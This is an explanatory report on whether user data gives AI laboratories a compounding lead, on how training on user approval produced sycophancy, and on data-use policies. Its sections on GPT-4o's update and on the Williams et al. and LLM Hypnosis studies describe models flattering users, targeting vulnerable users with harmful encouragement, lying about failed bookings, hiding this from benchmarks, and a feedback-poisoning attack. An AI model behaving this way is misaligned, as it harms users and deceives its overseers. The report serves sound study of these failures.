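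Researchers found both of these improvements without training on users' conversations, so deployment data probably contributed little to the efficiency of pre-training over this period. But user data are mostly used in post-training, which the study didn't cover, so its results can't rule out a large contribution there.

Efficiency gains after pre-training can be large. OpenAI reported that GPT-5's thinking mode did better than its earlier reasoning model, o3, while generating 50–80% fewer tokens. OpenAI didn't attribute any of this reduction to user data, and it is unclear whether any laboratory has published an estimate of how much deployment contributes to such gains.

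A laboratory could estimate user data's share of a year's efficiency progress by training one model with user data and another with the best data it could buy or generate, then measuring how much more compute the second needed to match the first model's performance. Suppose the second needed 1.2 times as much compute, in a year when efficiency improved fourfold overall. User data would then account for log(1.2) / log(4), or about 13%, of that progress.

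## How much does more user data help, and does the advantage compound?

A lead in users compounds only if the extra users supply more usable data, the data improve the model, and the improvement attracts still more users. A simple model shows how strong these links have to be. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. The loop gain, g, is the product of three elasticities:

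g = (effect of users on usable data) × (effect of data on quality) × (effect of quality on users)

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 1% more users supply 1% more usable data, 1% more data improves quality by 0.1%, and 1% better quality attracts 2% more users. Then

g = 1 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.2

If g is below 1, the final lead is the initial lead multiplied by 1 / (1 − g). Here that multiplier is 1.25, so a 10% lead in users would settle at 12.5%. A gain of 0.5 would double the initial lead, and a gain of 0.9 would multiply it by ten. If g is 1 or more, the lead keeps growing without limit.

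Quality has no natural unit, but the choice of scale doesn't affect g, because a scale that doubles the measured effect of data on quality also halves the measured effect of quality on users. Assuming constant elasticities is a more serious simplification. The effect of data on quality usually shrinks as data accumulate, so a loop could start with a high gain and slow down. Usable data may also grow less than proportionally with the number of users, because laboratories may not train on every conversation and later users often repeat what earlier ones asked.

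### Learning from everyone and learning from one person

*Data‐enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2023) models firms that compete while learning from their customers. It distinguishes across-user learning, which pools data from many customers, from within-user learning, which uses one customer's past behavior to improve the product for that customer. An assistant might use millions of conversations to learn how to explain tax rules, and one person's conversations to learn that this person wants short answers.

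Across-user learning could attract new customers and complete the loop, because it alone improves the product for someone who has never used it. Within-user learning gives existing customers a reason to stay, even if their data does nothing to attract others, because a rival's assistant would have to learn their preferences from scratch.

In Hagiu and Wright's model, a firm's advantage depends on the shape of its learning curve, how its curve differs from its rival's, how much data each firm has, and what customers believe. If the curve flattens early, a follower with much less data can nearly catch up. A firm that learns more from each conversation may also beat one that has more conversations.

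People often compare data flywheels to network effects, where a product becomes more useful as more people use it. Hagiu and Wright argue in *Data-enabled learning* that learning from data doesn't always create network effects, and that when it does, they are usually weaker than ordinary network effects and less likely to lock customers in. A likely reason is that customers depend less on each other's choices. A messaging app is useless if your friends leave it, but a search engine that learned from last year's users still works if many of them leave. Boston University's *When Data Can Give You a Competitive Edge* quotes Hagiu as writing that the belief in a cycle of data and customers that eventually marginalizes competitors "is usually wrong".

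### Measurements from search engines

Search engines provide some of the best evidence on the size of the loop gain. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) used internal logs from Microsoft's Bing to estimate how data affects quality, and an experiment with 2,354 people to estimate how quality affects users.

Researchers used Bing's logs to measure how often users clicked on the results for new queries as searches for each query accumulated. The click-through rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of searches, so each doubling added about the same amount. They estimated that the first 5,000 searches for a query raise the rate by 6.1 percentage points. The same formula implies that the next 5,000 add only about 0.6 points.

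Allcott and colleagues predict that access to Google's data would raise Bing's overall click-through rate from 23.5% to 24.8%. In their model of the US desktop market, Google has 89% of users and Bing has 11%, so Bing would have about nine times as much data as before. The implied elasticity is

log(24.8 / 23.5) / log(9) ≈ 0.025

This is a quarter of the invented figure of 0.1 above.

The experiment suggests that users don't respond strongly to quality either. The researchers paid some Google users $10 to switch to Bing for two weeks. For some of them, chosen at random, a browser extension reversed the order of Bing's ordinary results, putting the least relevant first. These people rated Bing's results as less relevant, but Bing's share fell by only 3.4 percentage points, though the true effect could be anywhere from nothing to a fall of about 9 points.

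Allcott and colleagues combined the two estimates and found that the feedback from data made changes in market share only about 1% larger. In the simple model, this corresponds to a loop gain of about 0.01, so 1,000 new users would bring in about ten more. The feedback remained small even when they assumed the strongest response to quality that their data allowed.

The researchers call this part of their work speculative. It relies on new queries, most of which never become popular, so they had to extrapolate to the popular ones. The result also applies to a rival that is already large. Bing is about three doublings behind the combined data of both engines, while a start-up with a thousandth of that combined data is about ten behind. If each doubling helps equally, the start-up would gain about three times as much from catching up.

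If the data loop is this weak, Google's enormous market share must have other causes. One is that most people in the experiment preferred Google. Another is that many underestimated Bing because they had no experience with it. When the researchers required Google users to choose a search engine, only 1.2% switched to Bing. Among Google users who accepted $10 to try Bing for two weeks, 33% kept it when they could choose freely. In the model, removing the effects of habit, inattention and mistaken beliefs would raise Bing's share from 11% to 24%. A company can therefore keep a large lead in users for years with little help from a data flywheel.

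### What happens if the leader has to share its data?

US District Judge Amit Mehta, who ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, considers user data much more important. In *United States v. Google LLC*, Mehta (2025) calls the volume of user data "the essential raw material" for building and improving a search engine, and finds that Google uses this data at every stage, from discovering web pages to ranking them. He ordered Google to share some of its web index and some data on users' behavior with qualified competitors, which can include companies that make chatbots. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) names OpenAI, Microsoft and DuckDuckGo among the companies that should have no difficulty renewing their qualification each year.

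Allcott and colleagues simulated a similar policy and found that Google's share would stay at 88.9%. Bing's results would improve slightly, but most Google users wouldn't notice because they would never try Bing. The result doesn't directly contradict Mehta's finding, because the simulation measured only the value of queries and clicks for ranking results. Mehta considered all the benefits of Google's scale, including better advertising and the revenue it brings. His order could also help companies much smaller than Bing.

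Consumer advocates and Google also disagree about the remedy. Sharma (2026), in *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work*, argues that the data could help rivals build their own search technology over several years if the data are recent and the terms flexible. But the order requires only a one-time snapshot, according to Business Standard's *Judge denies Google bid to pause search data-sharing order in monopoly case*. Google argues in *Why we’re appealing the DOJ Search distribution case* that sharing would endanger users' privacy and discourage rivals from building their own products. Hagiu and Wright also warn that mandatory sharing can hurt customers. For example, firms might compete less hard for early customers if they had to hand over what they learned from them.

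There may soon be better evidence than a simulation. In May 2026, Mehta refused to pause the order during Google's appeal, noting that any sharing was still at least months away. The Justice Department and Google have since asked the appeals court to hear arguments as early as December 9 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). Binding European Union rules now require Google to share anonymized search data with eligible search engines and chatbots that can search the web (Southern, 2026, *Google Must Share Anonymized Search Data With Rivals*). If rivals' results improve after they receive the data, researchers could estimate its value directly.

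### Training on Chatbot Arena

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) report one of the few controlled experiments on how the amount of user data affects language models. They fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model from the AI company Cohere, varying only the share of training data that came from Chatbot Arena. The rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks.

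The researchers then had GPT-4o compare each copy's answers with those of Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from Arena users. They also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

| Share of training data from the Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

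Training on Arena data more than doubled the win rate, but with diminishing returns. Each copy of the model trained on about 166,000 examples, if none were repeated. The first 50,000 or so Arena examples added 19.2 percentage points to the win rate, while the next 67,000 added only 7.2.

Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains on the Arena don't carry over to other tasks. The MMLU scores are weak evidence for this, because MMLU mostly tests knowledge that a model acquires in pre-training, and there was little reason to expect Arena conversations to raise the score. The copy with the most Arena data also scored higher on MMLU than the one with 30%, so the small declines may be noise. Real requests from another product would have been a better test.

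The experiment also doesn't isolate the value of users' judgements. Arena conversations include answers from many models, some of them much stronger than a 7-billion-parameter model. If the training examples kept those answers, part of the improvement came from distillation. Because the total amount of training was fixed, the Arena data also replaced other data. The result therefore shows that training on realistic requests helps on a test made of similar requests, but not that a laboratory with twice as many users would have a better model.

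Arena data went mostly to large companies. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%. This differs from a flywheel because Arena visitors don't choose which models they see. The organizers showed some companies' models much more often and removed open models more readily. Singh and several colleagues have a stake in the matter because they work at Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena.

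The study also shows why recent data are valuable. Of the requests in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025, so a company with December's data had already seen part of January's test. Requests changed considerably over longer periods, with the share in Russian rising from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. New requests also did better than old ones in Meta's live test. If data go out of date, a leader's stockpile loses value, which limits compounding, but a newcomer also can't catch up by buying one old collection.

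### When a company has too few users to learn anything

For some purposes, most clearly A/B tests, a small amount of data is almost useless, and a company benefits only once it has more than a threshold amount. Returns to data therefore don't diminish smoothly from the first user onwards.

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model gets more hearts than the old one. On Meta AI, about 0.1% of messages get a heart, so a 10% improvement would raise the rate from 0.1% to 0.11%. The usual formula for the number of messages needed per version is

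n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of this size. With rates of 0.001 and 0.0011, n is about 1.6 million messages per version, or 3.3 million in total.

ChatGPT receives that many messages in about two minutes. A product with 10,000 messages a day would need 11 months, by which time the developer would probably have replaced both versions. Detecting smaller improvements takes far more traffic. A 1% rise in the same rate requires about 158 million messages per version. ChatGPT would receive enough in about three hours, while a product with a million messages a day would need over ten months. Real tests need even more, because messages from the same person aren't independent.

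A large company can therefore find and keep many small improvements that a small company can't distinguish from chance. However, the amount of traffic needed depends heavily on the signal being measured. At Google, about 8% of turns with the coding assistant contained positive or negative wording. Detecting a rise from 8% to 8.8% takes only about 19,000 messages per version, or four days of traffic for the product with 10,000 messages a day. A small company can also pay people to compare the two models directly.

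Thresholds therefore give large companies an advantage over very small ones without necessarily helping the largest to pull away from the second largest.

### What can a laboratory use instead?

A lead in users matters less if rivals can get similar data elsewhere. The elasticity in the simple model should therefore measure how much user data improves an AI model that has already learned from everything else its developer can obtain.

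Paid experts can replace many users' judgements. A laboratory can choose which subject they cover and ask them to explain what is wrong with an answer, something users with a hard question often can't do. Experts can also write requests, as annotators did for InstructGPT. But every expert judgement costs money, and experts can only guess what millions of people will ask.

AI feedback is cheaper. A laboratory gives a strong model written criteria and has it compare or grade responses, as GitHub did when it used a reasoning model to grade suggested edits. The model doesn't tire, but it can repeat the same mistake millions of times, and its grades may not match what a particular user wanted.

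When a program can check the answer to a task, a lab can train the model with a verifiable reward. In programming, for example, the model writes code and gets a reward if the code passes the tests. The lab can repeat this as often as its computing capacity allows, without waiting for anyone to use the product. Cursor had plenty of users when it trained Composer 2.5, yet it still increased the number of artificial tasks 25-fold. Verifiable rewards are much less helpful for tasks such as writing a condolence letter, where no test can establish that the answer is right.

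Distillation lets a rival benefit from the leader's users. If a model has learned from its users to write clearer explanations, a rival can train its own model to imitate those explanations and pick up some of what the first model learned. This mainly helps rivals stay close to the leader, since a model that only imitates another is unlikely to overtake it by much.

The benefit of user data over these substitutes probably varies by task. In Jin and colleagues' experiment, users' complaints helped mainly on real requests, which suggests user data are harder to replace for unclear requests and matters of taste than for mathematics or code.

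### Does the best model attract the hardest problems?

A laboratory might also benefit from *which* users it attracts. People with the hardest problems have the most reason to use the most capable model. If one laboratory releases its best model and a rival releases only its second best, the first may receive requests that are more useful for training its next model, even if both have the same number of users. The same could apply to images and robotics.

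This would make the loop stronger than it would be from user numbers alone, because a better model would bring in better data as well as more of it. But a hard request is useful for training only if the developer can tell which attempts succeeded. In an extreme case, such as an unsolved conjecture in mathematics, all 16 attempts at a proof might fail and get the same score, so a method that compares each attempt with the average would produce no training signal. Problems at the edge of a model's ability, which it solves on only some attempts, are much more useful.

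A laboratory may be able to produce such problems itself by generating tasks with automatic checks, measuring how often the current model solves them, and keeping those of the right difficulty. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned in a related way, by playing against itself, so its opponent improved as it did. If this works well for mathematics and code, hard requests from users would add the most on tasks that have no automatic check, such as planning a research project or advising on an unusual legal dispute. It may take months to find out whether the plan or advice was good, and the developer may never learn the result.

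So far, user data have often helped less than expected, as Meta found with its chat characters. Even a company with the most demanding users can learn little from them. Extracting a useful signal from user data may become easier as methods improve, and laboratories would have more reason to work on it if other training data became scarce.

### Has the laboratory with the most users pulled away?

If the loop gain were close to 1, the laboratory with the most users should have moved steadily further ahead. ChatGPT gave OpenAI an enormous early lead in users. Mehta's opinion cites OpenAI's estimate of its share of the US chatbot market in December 2024, with Perplexity and Microsoft's Copilot making up most of the rest. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) lists the November 2024 Arena score of each laboratory's best model.

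| Laboratory | Share of US market, December 2024 | Arena score, November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | about 85% | 1340 |
| Google | 7% | 1303 |
| Anthropic | 3% | 1286 |

OpenAI had about 28 times Anthropic's share, but its 54-point lead means Arena visitors would prefer its model to Anthropic's only about 58% of the time. That may overstate the difference in general quality, because OpenAI also received the most Arena data. Elon Musk's xAI ranked third, at 1290, although it was founded only in March 2023.

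Rivals had also been catching up. In September 2023, Korinek and Vipra described GPT-4 as having a large technological lead. By November 2024, 20 months after GPT-4's release, 16 laboratories had models that scored higher than the original version, and several of these models were open. The best model in Meta's open Llama 3.1 series scored 1267, so Arena visitors would have preferred OpenAI's best model to it about 60% of the time.

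A short lag between closed and open models weakens a data advantage because a newcomer can start from an open model instead of building its own, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5. If the open model's developer learned from its own users, the newcomer gets some of that benefit.

This history is strong evidence that a data loop had not made OpenAI impossible to catch by 2024, but much weaker evidence against smaller benefits. OpenAI stayed at or near the top, and its user data may have helped. Its rivals may have caught up despite having less data, by spending more on computing or hiring good researchers. Chatbot market share is also a poor measure of useful data. Anthropic might learn more from a programmer who works with Claude all day than OpenAI would from many people who each ask ChatGPT for a recipe.

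The market could still become concentrated for other reasons. Korinek and Vipra emphasize the fixed costs of computing, data and talent, which a company can spread over more customers as it grows. Habit can also protect a leader, as it does in search. In November 2024, OpenAI's advantage in users was far larger than its advantage in quality, a difference Korinek and Vipra attribute to OpenAI having been first.

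## What goes wrong when users' approval becomes the target?

User data can also make a model worse. People sometimes approve of answers that are wrong or bad for them, and a developer who rewards approval in training will get more of those answers. One common result is sycophancy, a model's tendency to please or agree with the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests.

People like to hear that they are right, and users usually rate an answer before they know how things turned out. Someone who asks whether to quit a job can give an encouraging reply a thumbs up at once, but may need a year to find out whether it was good advice. Many users also can't check an answer, because they lack the expertise or didn't see part of the assistant's work.

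*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) examines this last preference. The 11 models in the study affirmed users' actions 50% more than people did, even when a user's message mentioned manipulating or deceiving someone. The researchers ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model. Sycophantic answers weakened participants' prosocial intentions, but participants rated these answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. Ratings and return visits would probably both have steered a developer towards the worse model.

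### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, noticeably more sycophantic. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI builds such updates by testing many small changes separately and then combining them in one model. It trains that model with several rewards, based on things such as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One of these changes added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

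OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. It believed the combined changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had likely amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

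An example with invented numbers shows how changes that seem harmless separately can have this effect. Suppose the primary reward scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while users' ratings score the flattering answer 3 points above the honest one. If the primary reward has a weight of 0.8 and the ratings 0.2, the honest answer's overall lead is

0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2

Moving 0.04 of the weight from the primary reward to the ratings shrinks the honest answer's lead to 0.04, so training still favors that answer. A second change of the same size brings the lead to −0.12, and training favors the flattering answer instead. A developer who tested each change separately would not have seen this reversal.

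Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests looked good and users in a small A/B test liked the new version, but some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. The testers were concerned mainly about its tone and style, and didn't specifically report sycophancy. None of the tests that OpenAI used to decide on releases tracked sycophancy, even though the company's published guidelines for its models discourage it. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions over the testers' concerns, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". The A/B test measured ratings, choices between two answers and patterns of use, so it was unlikely to expose a fault that came partly from rewarding good ratings.

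The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday, April 28, it began rolling back fully to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The problem may have started earlier. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) quotes Altman as saying that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the model "too sycophant-y and annoying".

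OpenAI published two slightly different explanations. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (April 29, 2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and described thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as something it already used to teach its models how to behave. In the second, from May 2, it described the reward based on ratings as an addition. Both can be true if OpenAI had previously used ratings in some other way, such as to select training examples, and the April update added a reward based on them. OpenAI didn't explain the earlier use, so it is unclear how much the April update changed.

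OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behavior, including its personality, as a reason to block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates.

### Learning which users to manipulate

GPT-4o's flattery was so widespread that users noticed it within days. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed that training on approval can also produce harm that is much harder to notice.

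They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe, and had other language models play its users. The simulated users gave a thumbs up to conversations they especially liked and a thumbs down to those they especially disliked. The researchers trained the model on these ratings, had the new version talk to simulated users, and repeated the process, which resembles a developer's cycle of release and retraining. They trained with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which requires only ratings of single responses, not preference pairs.

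The experiment covered four kinds of conversation in which users might reward bad behavior:

| Conversation | Why the ratings were misleading | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Users wanted support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage them |
| Booking a trip | Users couldn't see that the booking tool had failed | To claim success, or to talk them out of booking |
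| Advice on a risky act | Users who went ahead had a good experience at first | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Politics | Users liked agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. It also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only 2% of users susceptible, meaning harmful encouragement could win their approval. The model learned to give these users harmful encouragement while still giving the other 98% appropriate advice. In most of these experiments, the descriptions of susceptible users implied they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. But the result didn't depend on this hint, so the model could evidently use other differences between users.

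A small calculation shows why training favors this behavior. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ordinary users approve of good advice 60% of the time and harmful encouragement 10% of the time, while susceptible users approve of them 30% and 90% of the time. Good advice for everyone gets an average approval of

0.98 × 60% + 0.02 × 30% = 59.4%

Harmful encouragement for everyone gets only 11.6%. But good advice for ordinary users and harmful encouragement for susceptible ones gets

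0.98 × 60% + 0.02 × 90% = 60.6%

The targeted version therefore earns the highest reward. It would also win an A/B test if the test were large enough to detect a difference of 1.2 percentage points. In April 2025, 2% of ChatGPT's weekly users would have been 10 million people.

Standard public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity often didn't reveal the problem, because the models trained on approval scored about the same as the original. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the scores didn't differ at all. The models' written reasoning didn't reliably reveal the problem either, because it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

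Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They first mixed examples from public safety datasets into the training data. This did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting, even when these examples made up 75% of the data. It did improve the models' benchmark scores, which could mislead a developer into thinking it had worked.

The other remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. This often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions tested was clearly the best. In the booking setting, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead steered users away from booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at the destination. In the therapy and political settings, the filter flagged most harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behavior from the borderline cases that got through.

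These results show what models can learn when ratings are misleading, but they don't measure how often this happens in real products. The researchers acknowledge that the simulated users were sometimes unrealistic, particularly in the advice setting, but testing on real people would have exposed them to the harm. The 2% result also means the simulation needs to be accurate for only a small minority of users.

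### Users who mislead the model on purpose

Some users may give false ratings deliberately. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found that other users' honest ratings don't reliably outweigh them. In their experiments, a single user who could only write requests and rate the answers needed just several hundred interactions to change how a model responded to everyone after its next round of training. The model came to state false claims about an invented animal, repeat fake financial news and write insecure code.

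To test how far preference training can change what a model treats as fact, the researchers first put false examples directly into the training data, which an ordinary user can't do. The model then chose the false claim in 97% of multiple-choice trials and stated it in 93% of answers to open questions. Many researchers had assumed that preference training mainly changes a model's tone and style. The model's score on a short test of general knowledge fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%, so a developer who checked only general ability would have missed the change.

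These were laboratory tests on models with about 7 billion parameters. In the main experiments, 10% of the 2,000 training examples were false. One person's ratings would be a far smaller share of the data for a product like ChatGPT. However, Hillel and colleagues cite research that found the success of such attacks depends on the number of bad examples rather than their share. If that holds for user ratings, a large user base offers less protection than it seems to.

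The researchers call on developers to audit user feedback and to be cautious about training on it unfiltered. A developer could also limit how many training examples come from one account, though this wouldn't stop someone with many accounts.

### Rewarding honesty as well as approval

The most common safeguard against a misleading reward is to combine several rewards. How well this works depends on how they are balanced, as GPT-4o showed. Meta's experimental assistant was rewarded for helpfulness and safety as well as for hearts from users, and it still learned to say goodbye to earn hearts.

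OpenAI later added a reward aimed at the problem itself. For GPT-5, it scored the sycophancy of responses to realistic conversations and used the scores in training. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives these results, where lower scores are better:

| Model | Sycophancy score in offline tests |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.145 |
| GPT-5, fast model | 0.052 |
| GPT-5, thinking model | 0.040 |

In early A/B tests on real traffic, the fast model gave sycophantic responses 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users. These are large improvements, but OpenAI measured them itself and didn't publish how common sycophancy was before. The new reward can also miss subtle flattery, in which case training may make the flattery subtler instead of removing it, much as filtering did in the booking experiment.

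Outside tests support part of OpenAI's claim, but they cover the most serious consequences of excessive agreement rather than everyday flattery. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, simulated over 50,000 conversations between users in a mental health crisis and 77 versions of leading models. In August 2026, it reported that newer models responded much better to obvious crises but still sometimes responded poorly in less clear cases, such as role-play about suicide. According to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, Transluce also found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce potentially delusional beliefs, and researchers in New York and London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o.

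What harm GPT-4o caused is still in dispute. Digital Trends reports that plaintiffs had filed at least 13 lawsuits against OpenAI over the model by October 2026. The outlet notes that reported links between long conversations and suicides or violence don't establish that the chatbot caused the suicides or violence.

A company can also lose goodwill by reducing sycophancy, as OpenAI did when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 and users protested. OpenAI (2026) said some paying users had wanted more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to a new model. Others had become attached to GPT-4o's people-pleasing style, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). OpenAI permanently removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

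### Asking other judges, or waiting

A developer can also have annotators judge the responses and use real conversations mainly as a source of prompts, as Meta did with its chat characters. Annotators are harder than users to manipulate individually because the model usually has no information about the person who will rate its response, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general.

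Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which RLHF taught models to convince human evaluators that wrong answers to factual and coding questions were right. Annotators may also prefer answers that agree with them, though it is unclear how much of the sycophancy in language models comes from RLHF and how much from pre-training.

Specialists can judge some things that neither users nor ordinary annotators can. In October 2025, OpenAI said that work with more than 170 mental health experts had led to a 65–80% reduction in responses that fell short of its standards. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) describes a public test it later developed with more than 80 licensed experts, which covers everyday stress and relationships as well as emergencies. This approach replaces the user's approval with a professional's view of what would help, but it is expensive and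 works only in fields with recognized experts.

Waiting for outcomes before judging advice should help when the advice looks good only at first. In its April 29 post, OpenAI promised to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily. The longer list of changes it published three days later doesn't include this promise, and it is unclear whether the company has kept it.

The choice of outcome matters as much as the delay. Participants in the sycophancy experiments were more willing to return to the model that flattered them, so rewarding return visits could make sycophancy worse. It might be better to ask users a month later whether they still think the advice was good, but few would answer, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. Williams and colleagues expect that better methods for training on long-term results will make manipulation more effective, because a model could learn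 to influence users over many messages. They tried training over up to ten steps, but it was too unstable to show a significant increase in harm.

### Tests that can stop a release

A test that can block a release is useful only if it measures something other than approval. GPT-4o passed its A/B test but failed in use. It had no test for sycophancy, which would probably have been a better safeguard than a larger A/B test. Researchers have since built broader tests of how models affect people. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, tested ten models in 48,540 simulated conversations. The models showed desirable behavior in 68.7% of evaluations but avoided undesirable behavior in only 53.1%. They did worst at supporting users' own learning, where they avoided undesirable behavior in 16.3% of evaluations. Training on approval may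 explain some of this, since a user in a hurry may prefer a finished answer to a lesson, but the study didn't test the cause.

General tests can still miss a model that behaves badly with only a few people. Williams and colleagues therefore recommend examining suspicious responses to the kinds of conversations used in training. Usually only the developer can do this, because outsiders don't have those conversations. Even with those conversations, an automatic judge may miss subtle steering, as it did in the booking and advice settings.

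### Faults that users find first

Wide use also exposes faults that tests before release miss. Users discovered GPT-4o's sycophancy over a weekend, after OpenAI's offline tests, expert testers and A/B test had all failed to stop it. OpenAI argues that real use helps it spot subtle problems, such as changes in tone, that it can't fully predict. OpenAI also learned from the update how many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it hadn't treated as a main concern.

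User reports can then improve later tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a test based on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. On these difficult cases, GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than its predecessor's, but its responses had an error only 3% less often, partly because they contained more claims. Transluce also made its simulated crises more realistic by using anonymized information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how people use ChatGPT and Claude for support.

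Using complaints this way is safer than using them as a reward. If a user wrongly flags a correct answer, a person or another model can check it before it enters the test, whereas in a reward the same mistake directly pushes the model towards a worse answer. Developers can also learn from real conversations without exposing users to a new model. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI had it write new final replies to anonymized conversations with the previous model, then checked the replies for violations of the company's rules. OpenAI considers the method experimental and sometimes biased, but says it has been able to predict whether violations would become much more common.

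Users can report only the faults they notice. If a booking tool fails and the assistant gives a traveler a false confirmation, the traveler will eventually find out and complain. But if the assistant talks the traveler out of the trip instead, they may never learn that the tool failed.

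## Which conversations may a laboratory train on?

Individuals can usually opt out of having their conversations used for training, and contracts with businesses normally rule it out from the start. A laboratory's traffic can therefore grow without its usable data growing, and vice versa.

### Individuals and organizations

On ChatGPT's Free, Plus and Pro plans, a setting called "Improve the model for everyone" is on by default, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, so paying for a subscription doesn't take a user's chats out of training. Whether the account belongs to a person or an organization matters more. By default, OpenAI doesn't train on content from its business, education and healthcare workspaces, or on requests through its API, which lets other companies build its models into their own software.

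Most other large developers follow this pattern. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes a setting that lets individuals control this use, and a separate page for business customers states that Anthropic does not train on their data by default. xAI (2025), now SpaceXAI, lets individuals opt out of their data being used to train its Grok models, but people who use Grok without logging in cannot opt out in some regions outside the EU and UK.

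Gemini users lose more than ChatGPT users when they opt out of training. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* ties training to a setting called Keep Activity, which also saves the user's chats. Someone who turns it off loses the record of future chats and access to some connected apps, whereas ChatGPT users can opt out and keep their history.

Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) allowed Google to improve its products using developers' requests from the free tier, but not requests from paying customers. Developers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK got the paid terms even if they paid nothing.

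Meta has some of the broadest terms. Meta says in *Privacy Matters* (2023, updated November 2025) that it uses what people share with its AI features to improve its products, including in chats with businesses that use those features. It may also train on messages that people share with its AI, so a private message can become training data if a recipient shares it with Meta AI.

| Service | Individuals' data that may enter training | How to decline | Data from organizations |
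|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Free, Plus and Pro | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone", or use a temporary chat | Only if the organization opts in |
| Claude (Anthropic) | Free, Pro and Max, including coding sessions | Change the privacy setting, or use an incognito chat | Only if the customer allows it or sends feedback |
| Gemini (Google) | Personal accounts with Keep Activity on | Turn off Keep Activity, or use a temporary chat | Office accounts only with permission; paid API requests excluded |
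| Meta AI (Meta) | Anything people share with the AI features | Objection form for Europeans | People's chats with businesses that use Meta's AI may be included |
| Grok (xAI) | Consumer accounts | Turn off "Improve the model", or use Private Chat | Excluded |
| Copilot (GitHub) | Free, Pro and Pro+ | Change the privacy setting | Business and Enterprise plans excluded |

### Why a thumbs down can override an opt-out

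If a ChatGPT user who has opted out of training rates an answer, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation. Anthropic has a similar rule, which also covers business accounts, though the account owner can disable the rating buttons. When a Google user with Keep Activity off sends feedback about one answer, Google also receives the last 24 hours of their chats, along with any uploaded files and data from connected apps.

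| Company | How long it normally keeps chats | After the user declines training | What feedback adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | The same; temporary chats up to 30 days | The whole conversation |
| Anthropic | 5 years | 30 days | The whole conversation, for up to 5 years |
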